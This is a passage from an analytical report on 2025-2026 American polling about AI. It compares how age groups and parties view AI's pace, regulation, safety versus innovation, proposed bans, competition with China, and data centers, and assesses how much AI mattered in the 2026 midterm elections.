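Economists disagree about whether that harm is real. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They compared employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with employment in less exposed ones. From late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no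 such fall. They adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, so a bad year at particular companies can't explain the result.

Other studies from 2025 found little effect on workers as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the US workforce had changed only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that part of the change started before ChatGPT was released. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours.

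Some critics of the payroll study also point to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and to overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Adjusting for shocks to whole firms only partly answers this objection, because a company that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first, with or without AI.

The studies may not conflict as much as they seem. If a fifth of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall in employment in those occupations would remove about 2.6% of the age group's jobs. That would be a serious loss for new graduates in those fields, but it would hardly show in figures for the whole workforce. None of these studies covers 2026, so they can't show how well founded young people's fears were when AP-NORC interviewed them.

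Even if the fears are justified, they don't set young adults apart from most other people of working age. In Pew's June survey, people aged 30 to 64 were just as likely to expect fewer jobs, and only people 65 and older, most of whom have retired, were less likely to. In 2024, 61% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, and they have since caught up with the middle-aged.

Job fears could explain part of AP-NORC's gap between under-30s and people 60 and older. For example, if people who expect fewer jobs are 30 points more likely to say "too fast", Pew's 10-point difference in that expectation between the youngest and oldest adults would create an age gap of 3 points. But job fears don't explain well why under-30s are 9 points more likely than people in their 30s and 40s to expect AI to harm society. However, Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, and some 45-year-olds may have expected beginners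 to lose jobs rather than themselves.

Jobs are also not the top national concern for most young people. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) interviewed 2,018 people in March and April. Of the 342 students at four-year colleges, 70% thought their classmates would have difficulty finding a permanent job. But only 1% of all respondents named jobs or unemployment when asked which national issue concerned them most. Far more named the economy in general, prices or war.

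### Do they think AI is making them less capable?

Worry about creativity separates young adults from older ones more clearly than worry about jobs does. In Pew's February survey, a fifth of under-30s said that chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 2% of people 65 and older. Part of that difference is because most older people don't use chatbots. But even among users, the share falls with each step up in age, from about 30% in the youngest group to 9% in the oldest.

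Young users are not hostile to chatbots overall. About 38% said chatbots helped their creativity, slightly more than the share who said chatbots hurt it. But among users aged 50 to 64, nearly three times as many said chatbots helped their creativity as said they hurt it.

One possible reason for the age difference is that many young adults are still learning skills that older people acquired before chatbots existed. A 55-year-old who drafts a letter with AI already knows how to write one, but a student may never get enough practice. Some respondents to Change Research's survey predicted that dependence on AI would weaken critical thinking across society. However, those respondents were not all young, and Pew asked about creativity, not learning.

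Young adults also worry about how AI will affect work they haven't started yet. In Harvard's November 2025 poll, 41% thought AI would make work less meaningful, and 14% thought it would make it more meaningful.

The evidence on relationships is weaker. McClain and Park write that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make human connection harder to find. But when Pew asked in February, only 7% of all adults said chatbots hurt their own relationships, and the answers differed little by age. Young people seem to fear a loss of connection in society that few have noticed in their own lives.

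### Does the environment matter more to the young?

Concern about the environment probably adds to young women's unease, but few people bring it up unprompted. When Change Research asked voters how AI would change things over the next five years, dozens of them, disproportionately younger women, mentioned its use of water and energy. They came from both parties. One young woman who strongly identified as a Republican wrote, "I don't want to have to fight for water in five years."

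Even 80 such answers would be less than 5% of the 1,741 people surveyed. About one in five of those who answered the question wrote about job loss and its economic effects. But open questions understate a concern, because people write only what comes to mind first. When Annenberg asked directly about building data centers nearby, people under 30 were more opposed than any older group.

This explanation also overlaps with party. Democrats are more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental impact, and two-thirds of young women are Democrats. The 2 points of the age gap that party mix explains therefore already include part of any effect of environmental worry, and adding the two would count that part twice.

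Young people's worries don't necessarily make them the most pessimistic group. Change Research also found that, among voters who expected AI to change their lives, people 65 and older were the most negative about the future, with 44% expecting mostly negative changes. The figure for all ages was nearly the same, at 43%.

### A longer future, or a gloomier one?

Young adults will live with the consequences of AI for longer than older adults will. A 25-year-old can expect to see another five decades of it, and a 75-year-old perhaps one. If this were the main reason young adults worry, pessimism should fall steadily with age.

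Pew's figures don't fit that pattern. The share expecting AI to be negative for them personally is 37% among under-30s, 30% among people aged 30 to 49, and 28% in both older groups. Most of the drop comes around age 30, even though people in their 30s still have most of their lives ahead of them. Excluding those who were not sure, the shares are 42%, 36%, 35% and 39%. These fit the pattern even less well, because the oldest adults are more pessimistic than the middle-aged.

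Worry about AI may instead be part of a more general pessimism. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) describes Harvard's latest poll of 2,024 people aged 18 to 29, conducted from 30 September to 7 October 2026. For the first time, the share who expected to be worse off than their parents (27%) was larger than the share who expected to be better off (25%), although the difference was within the margin of error. Five years earlier, 39% had expected to be better off and 17% worse off. Over nearly the same period, the share of under-30s more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% to 55% in Pew's surveys.

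These two trends could have a common cause, such as high living costs, or worry about AI could be one reason for the gloom. Many things changed over those five years, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Young people were most likely to see rising prices as a serious threat to their financial security (79%), ahead of the power of large corporations and trade wars (both 68%). Harvard asked the same people in November 2025 about AI and about their finances compared with their parents', so it could use that data to test the connection. If those who expected to be worse off than their parents were no more worried about AI than the rest, general pessimism would be a poor explanation for the worry about AI.

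### Will the worry fade as they get older?

Young people's worry may come from being young, from belonging to a particular generation, or from recent events. If it comes from being young, perhaps because they are looking for a first job, it should fade as they settle into work, but if it comes from their generation's experience, they will carry it into middle age. In *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026), IOP director Betsy Fischer Martin favors a generational explanation for young people's general disillusion. She says they came of age amid polarization, distrust of institutions and COVID-19, and that "This is all they've known."

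A single poll can't separate age from generation, because everyone who was 25 in September 2026 was also born in 2000 or 2001. Repeated polls help but can't separate them completely. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so researchers can't change one of the three while holding the other two constant.

Pew's yearly figures show that turnover in the age group cannot alone explain the recent rise in worry among the young. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over those two years, about a sixth of the group turned 30 and new adults replaced them. If those who remained had kept the group's average view, the share would have reached only 49%, even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited. Many young people must therefore have changed their minds. Getting older is also an unlikely cause,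 since the group covered the same ages in both years.

The share of under-30s more concerned than excited about AI rose by 26 points between 2022 and 2026. A shift towards the Democrats isn't the cause, because Pew's party surveys found that 55% of under-30s were Democrats in 2022 and 54% in 2026.

That leaves recent events, which must have affected young people more than others. From 2024 to 2026, concern rose 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, fell 9 points among those aged 50 to 64, and did not change among those 65 and older. The polls don't show which events mattered and can't show whether under-30s reacted more strongly because of their stage of life or their generation.

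Pew could start by grouping its yearly answers on AI by year of birth, as it already does for party identification. People born from 1992 to 1996 were in their late 20s when Pew first asked about AI in daily life in 2021, and nearly all have since turned 30. If their concern has risen as much as that of people still in their 20s, the worry is more likely to last.

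## Do people who say AI is too fast agree on what to do about it?

Most people who say AI is moving too fast probably agree that AI companies should face safety rules, and most probably don't want development to stop. In 2026 polls, about three-quarters or more of voters put safety ahead of innovation. But when AIPI offered voters a choice between safety requirements and a ban on building more powerful AI, only 21% chose the ban.

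Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points on the pace of AI, but by less than 10 points on most questions about safety rules, and on a few they don't differ at all. They also differ by 22 points in their views of what the government has done so far. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support restrictions that keep AI technology away from rival countries.

### What can "too fast" mean?

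Someone who says AI is developing too fast may mean that it is advancing faster than society can adapt, that the government should regulate it, or that companies should slow down or stop. AP-NORC asked only about pace. The Epoch Times nevertheless reported the poll's age figures as support for slowing AI. Many people who answered "too fast" may well support that, but the question didn't measure how many do.

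The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed have different worries. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks but thinks he can't do anything to control AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, wants regulation that protects children and privacy. In the story, neither calls for development to stop.

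Fear that society can't keep up with AI is very common. In a March online survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, 77% were concerned that AI could eliminate entire industries faster than new ones can be created, and 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses. Retraining or income support might satisfy many of these people even if AI development didn't slow down.

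Many people also want AI development to slow down but feel they have to adapt to it. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's digest of other organizations' polls, includes a March Ipsos survey. In it, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both.

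### What do people want the government to prioritize?

AP-NORC also asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The table combines its release with the AP story.

| Goal | Adults calling it extremely or very important | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares |
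| Minimizing environmental harm | A majority | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | A majority | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar shares |
| Competing with other countries, such as China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

Support for human control extends well beyond people who think AI is moving too fast. About 80% of adults rated human control highly and 64% said "too fast", so at least 16% of adults, nearly half of those who didn't say "too fast", still rated control highly. If 80% of Republicans also rated it highly, then at least 26% of Republicans did so without saying "too fast", which is more than half of the Republicans who didn't say it. A Republican can think the pace is about right and still want firm control, so the parties can agree on this goal despite their gap on pace.

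The agreement on innovation is more surprising, since the Republican president promotes fast AI development. Republicans stand out on economic growth and competition with other countries, the main reasons Trump gives for moving fast.

Respondents could rate every goal highly, including both human control and innovation, so the ratings don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

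"Human control" can also mean different things, such as preventing an advanced system from escaping its developers or just having a person approve a loan. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let unsupervised AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Around half would not use AI for those decisions at all. Someone thinking of parole hearings and someone thinking of runaway AI would both have told AP-NORC that human control was very important, but they may want different laws.

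### Has the government done too little?

The party gap on regulating AI is as wide as the gap on its pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little. The 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little.

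Few people in either party want less regulation. In the summer, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it had done "about the right amount" (31% to 12%).

Trust in the government in power may explain part of this gap, since Trump was president during both of Annenberg's surveys. Pew asked a related but differently worded question in 2024, under Biden. According to Public Citizen, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little AI regulation than too much, a gap of only 9 points. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also fits this explanation, since it found that majorities of Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

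The party gap is much wider when pollsters name politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. This 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

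The same release shows that many people who expect AI to benefit the country also want more regulation. Among those who expected a very negative impact on the country, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

### Safety or innovation?

The parties are much closer when they choose between safety and innovation. In the September survey *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar result from a May Fox News poll, in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. Both gaps between Democrats and Republicans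 could be due to chance.

Republican support for AI safety rules stayed high even when Gallup mentioned a drawback, which makes safety harder to choose. In a 2025 Gallup survey listed by Public Citizen, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Republican figure is 25 points higher than the share of Republicans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so many Republicans who are comfortable with the current pace would apparently accept a slower one in exchange for safety rules.

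### How many people want AI development to stop?

People's answers depend heavily on which alternative they are offered. In its June poll, AIPI gave the same likely voters three choices about AI regulation, each between two of three policies. A ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. "Guardrails" would require developers to take safety and security measures, including ones to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The third policy was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

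| Policy | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | +17 |
| Ban | Guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | +8 |
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Guardrails | Ban | 66% | 64% | 69% | −5 |

Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation. If people answered consistently, about two-thirds of those who chose a ban over no regulation would rather have guardrails. They seem to have chosen the ban because it was the only form of regulation offered.

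The party gap on the ban also fell, from 17 points to 8, though part of that drop could be chance. The 17-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 10 points, while the 8-point gap is about the size of its margin.

These figures suggest that at most about a third of people who say "too fast" want development to stop. This rough estimate assumes that AIPI's voters resembled AP-NORC's adults, and that everyone who preferred the ban to guardrails also thought AI was developing too fast. On those assumptions, 21 of every 64 people who said "too fast" would prefer the ban. The share is almost the same for Democrats (26 of 76) and Republicans (18 of 54). The estimate is a maximum because some supporters of a ban may have other reasons, such as opposition to AI at any speed.

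By this estimate, people in both parties who think AI is moving too fast want much the same thing, although the parties differ in how many people hold that view. The comparison is inexact because the polls took place three months apart and AIPI's party figures leave out independents who lean toward a party.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that voters choose mandatory standards over every alternative. Its results do show that, but the wording probably raised support for standards. The description of guardrails mentions bioweapons and loss of control, which few people would want to leave unregulated, but not downsides such as higher prices or slower medical progress.

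Other polls that report majorities for a pause may have the same problem as AIPI's question, which made people choose between a ban and no regulation. Public Citizen cites a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That is nearly the same as the 63% in AIPI's poll who preferred a ban to no regulation, and the share might also have been much lower if people could have chosen mandatory safety standards instead.

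### Does the prospect of helping China change people's minds?

Mentioning competition with China reduces support for regulation among Republicans, mainly when the question includes China getting ahead. Fox's December question mentioned only staying ahead of China, and most voters still chose careful development. The poll behind *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) made the tradeoff more explicit. Respondents chose between keeping AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and having the United States develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

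Among Trump voters who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, 42% chose safe and well-regulated AI and 42% chose the other option. Among his other voters, 54% chose safe and well-regulated AI. Both shares are at least 25 points below the 79% of Republicans in Gallup's survey who accepted safety rules even if they slowed development. Trump voters and Republicans aren't identical groups, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Republicans worry more about losing to China than about slow progress.

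Two other polls differ on which party is more willing to risk China getting ahead in AI. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) covers a March survey of 1,000 registered voters. In that survey, 43% thought limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead, while a third thought strict rules were riskier. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk (48% to 42%), but a difference this small could easily be chance.

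A month later, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and found a clear party difference in the other direction. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of all voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

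Most people consider U.S. leadership in AI at least somewhat important, but fewer than half consider it highly important. In June, 43% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all. The 43% is close to AP-NORC's result for competing with China. Some people may doubt that the United States is ahead, since 36% told Pew that China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was.

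### Should states make their own AI laws?

Majorities in both parties accept state AI laws, at least until Congress acts. In AIPI's June poll, half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, and another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, while 16% would stop states from regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% chose one of the two answers that allow state laws, as did 67% of Republicans.

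The divide was wider on an actual proposal in Congress. In November 2025, YouGov asked voters about using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI. Public Citizen reports that 70% of Harris voters and 43% of Trump voters opposed this. Only 25% of Trump voters supported it, so about a third gave neither answer. Much of the 27-point gap therefore comes from undecided Trump voters, who may come to support or oppose the proposal once they hear arguments.

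### Who paid for the polls?

Much of the evidence on specific policies comes from groups that want regulation. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an official of the related AI Policy Network uses the results to call for AI legislation. The conservative Institute for Family Studies worked with YouGov on the poll about state laws. The sponsor of *Trump and AI* is unknown.

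Support for AI safety rules in general doesn't seem to depend much on who sponsors the poll. AIPI found that 78% preferred guardrails to no regulation, and Fox and Gallup both found 80% support on their questions about safety. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so it had little reason to want a result favoring slower development.

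A February 2026 poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, also found agreement on human control. According to Public Citizen, which cites the poll, 81% in both parties said humans should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

Polls sponsored by groups that want more control over AI don't always produce higher figures, either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry opposed when he ran for Congress in New York. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in AP-NORC's poll.

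The results on bans and pauses are less reliable because they come mainly from AIPI and the Future of Life Institute. Public Citizen also overstates its evidence when it says in its summary that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 17% said expert-level AI should never be developed.

### Do young adults want more regulation?

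The youngest and oldest adults do not differ consistently on policy. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and older said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring survey, the shares were 70% and 73%. Both differences are within the margin of error of about 10 points. In both surveys, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say "too little".

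Fox found a large age gap in May, with older voters wanting more protection. Among voters 65 and older, 88% put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older voters were also more likely than young voters to call federal action on AI regulation urgent (84% vs. 69%).

Some of the difference may come from whom people trust to regulate AI. In its December poll, Fox News found that younger voters wanted the technology industry to monitor its own creations, while voters 65 and older preferred Congress. A young person who has little faith in Congress could think AI is moving too fast without considering federal regulation urgent. This wouldn't explain why Annenberg found young adults just as likely as older ones to say the government had done too little.

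### When does the party gap grow or shrink?

The table sets the pace question beside policy questions from 2026. The percentages are the shares giving the answer described.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | +22 |
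| Coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News, May | About 60% | About 40% | About +20 |
| Review advanced AI, or help US companies develop it quickly | AIPI, June | 74% | 62% | +12 |
| Prioritize safety over innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Guarantee an "off switch" for the most powerful AI | AIPI, June | 88% | 83% | +5 |
| Pass a bill requiring safety tests before release | AIPI, June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
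| Create a formal safety review by executive order | AIPI, June | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Limit sharing of AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | AIPI, June | 61% | 72% | −11 |

Republicans support safety checks before release about as much as Democrats do when asked about a concrete measure, but less when the alternative is helping American companies. AIPI's bill on safety tests, for example, had identical support in both parties. When people had to choose between reviewing advanced models and helping US companies develop AI quickly, support for review was 12 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

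Responses to the formal safety review also suggest that Republicans are more supportive of oversight when they imagine Trump's administration doing it. AIPI described the review as something White House officials were considering, and Republicans supported it as much as Democrats did.

International cooperation is the only policy here on which majorities of the two parties can disagree. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. AIPI asked about shared safety standards, comparing them to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Republicans supported those standards by 49% to 33%, only 6 points behind Democrats, even though the question included a warning that China might keep developing AI without restrictions.

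## Does either party gain votes from these divides?

Either party probably gains only a few votes from these divides. In September, about as many Americans trusted the Democrats on AI as trusted the Republicans, and most preferred neither. In the November 2026 congressional elections, AI mattered much less to voters than the cost of living or government corruption. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, but they were already well ahead for other reasons.

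Data centers are a partial exception. Democrats who campaigned against them did well, and the issue may have helped decide one or two close races. But voters rejected data centers in Republican areas as well as Democratic ones, and they seem to have worried more about electricity bills than about the pace of AI.

### Which party do people trust on AI?

A party can gain votes from an issue if people think it would handle that issue better than the other party, and if they care about the issue when they vote. The political scientist John Petrocik called the first condition "issue ownership" in a 1996 article.

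Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI in September. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The other 17% or so trusted both equally.

Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans trusted their own party more on AI, while roughly three in ten in each party said neither. If Democrats and Republicans made up the same shares of adults as in July, people who trusted their own party more account for about 18 percentage points of the share of adults who trusted each party more. That would mean roughly four in five of the people who trusted a party more on AI already supported it.

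Thinking AI is moving too fast doesn't necessarily make people prefer one party either. In the same poll, 64% said "too fast" but only 44% trusted one party more than the other. At least 20% of adults therefore said "too fast" without preferring either party, which is nearly a third of those who gave that answer.

A Fox News poll from April appears to show much more trust in both parties. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) reports that 51% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought the Republicans would, so nearly everyone (97%) picked a party.

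The table compares this result with four later ones. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) covers the New York Times/Siena poll. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked about AI in the October poll with the small design effect mentioned earlier. The last column leaves out everyone who didn't name a party.

| Poll, 2026 | Population | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or unsure | Democratic share of those naming a party |
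|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Adults | 26% | 19% | 55% | 58% |

Fox and AP-NORC found almost the same balance between the parties among people who named one. Fox offered no "neither" option, so people who trust neither party on AI probably chose the one they usually support. That raises both parties' figures a lot but barely changes the balance between them. Fox's 51% therefore mostly measures party loyalty, and AP-NORC's 23% is a better guide to how many people think the Democrats would do better on AI.

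The two October polls are more favorable to Democrats. The margin of error for a lead between two answers in one poll is

2m × √(a + b − (a − b)²)

where m is the poll's published margin and a and b are the two shares. For the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos result, which comes from a half-sample with a margin of 2.8 points, this gives 3.7 points. The Democrats' 7-point lead is therefore unlikely to be chance, while their 2-point lead in AP-NORC's poll, with a margin of 3.8 points, could easily be.

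Part of the October lead may reflect a general move towards the Democrats. In the same series of polls, their lead among registered voters in the race for the House grew from 3 points in July to 8 in October. AI was also far from their best issue, as they led by 23 points on health care and 14 on the cost of living. Of the 13 issues in the poll, AI had the highest share of people who trusted neither party (49%), ahead of corruption (41%).

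Democrats led on every issue except AI in the September New York Times/Siena poll. Republicans led on AI by 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Rothschild suggests that voters struggle to tell what either party plans to do about AI because politicians keep changing their positions.

### How much did AI matter to voters?

The share of voters who say AI matters to them depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Almost nobody names it as the single most important issue, but sometimes half of voters or more say yes when asked whether AI or data centers were a factor.

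Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the pre-election results in *Was this the AI election?* for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) compared news organizations' surveys from around Election Day. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reported a post-election result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
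|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers are the most important issue, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI is the most important problem facing the US | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Data centers are the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial factor | 23% |
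| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Data centers influenced their vote a lot or some, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Data centers influenced their vote a lot or some, asked directly | 57% |

The two TrueDot.ai figures on influence come from an experiment on 1,952 registered voters. The pollster asked a random half how strongly the candidates' stances on data centers had affected their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those stances had affected their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that second half, 33% said "a lot" or "some".

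The 24-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the direct question must encourage people to credit an issue with some influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, which is a reason to be cautious about the 3% in the table. This doesn't weaken the comparison between the two halves of the sample, because the survey assigned the questions at random.

The exit polls probably exaggerate the influence of AI in the same way. In NBC's, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, followed by the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). People who call nearly every issue a major factor can't all have voted on the basis of data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats the exit polls as proof that data centers were a top issue, but EconoTimes' *Costs and Health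 Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a pre-election AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

None of the questions in the table were about the pace of AI, and most were about data centers, so the answers can't show how many people voted the way they did because they thought AI was developing too fast.

Campaigns did act as if AI mattered. Hashim and colleagues note that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic campaign advertising, ahead of crime. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public messaging advice to allied groups in almost half of key battleground races. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

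A small group of committed voters can still decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favor AI safety rules, argues that politics is about combining such groups. But a group changes the result only if it favors one party and its members would otherwise have voted differently. If AI were the top issue for 3% of voters and shifted their vote from an even split to 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, the Democrats' national lead would grow by 0.6 points.

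### What did the votes on data centers show?

On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centers. Mills, citing the election website Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Lundry, who tracked the results, counted 47 measures in 10 states and found that the restrictive side won 46.

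The only exception, a vote in Harwood, North Dakota, is weak evidence of support for data centers. About three-quarters of 430 voters there rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects, but the ballot wording did not mention data centers.

Large majorities voted to restrict data centers in both Republican and Democratic areas. In Morgan County, Illinois, which Trump won easily in 2024, 88% voted for restrictions. In Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles, 83% voted to lock in a ban, with some ballots still uncounted. In Wilmington, Ohio, which is also in a strongly Republican area, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions that would have allowed data centers on rural land. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

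Places that hold such a vote are not typical, because many of them already face a proposed data center. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures in total. But the results match national surveys. In the CBS News exit poll, which Lundry describes, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

The party gap on a nearby data center was 25 points, about as wide as the gap AP-NORC found on the pace of AI. But on each question, majorities of both parties took the same side.

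People can oppose a data center without wanting AI to slow down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% favored a pause. In the same group, 40% would oppose a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% would support one.

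Opposition also grows when the data center would be closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers nationally (40% to 40%), but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town. In the TrueDot.ai survey, the top concern about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), while 15% named the harms of AI itself. The ballot measures are therefore strong evidence that people don't want to live near a data center, but weak evidence about the pace of AI.

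### Did AI help Democrats win Congress?

AI may have helped Democrats a little in the 2026 midterms. By mid-November, they had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm WilmerHale. The advisory calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, but it lists AI as one of many factors behind the result.

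Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim wants strong AI regulation and had called Trump's position "terrible policy", so he had reason to claim a larger effect. By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

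Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers did win important races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) cites the new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with many data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised to halt new data center approvals. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running ads that called her "Data Center Darline".

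However, Democrats also won where data centers were not a major issue, and their 8-point lead in October would have produced large gains anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on data centers with similar candidates who didn't, and no such study seems to exist yet.

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. The article doesn't account for how many House Republicans in competitive districts were boosters. If most were, the figure would mean little.

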